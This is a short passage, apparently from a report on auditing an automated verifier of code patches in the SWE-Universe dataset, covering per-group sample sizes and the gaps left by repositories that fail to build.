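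Setting a separate limit for each group of patches increases the number of failing patches needed. Three languages and three levels of difficulty make nine groups, and a 2% limit in each would require 1,341 failing patches. A 5% limit would require 531.

A larger sample does not help with repositories that will not build, because the developer cannot run their tests. Builds in *SWE-Universe* failed more often for C and C++ than for Python, so an audit would leave out a larger share of the C and C++ code than of the Python code. The developer would have to infer the verifier's error rate on the omitted code from code that does build.
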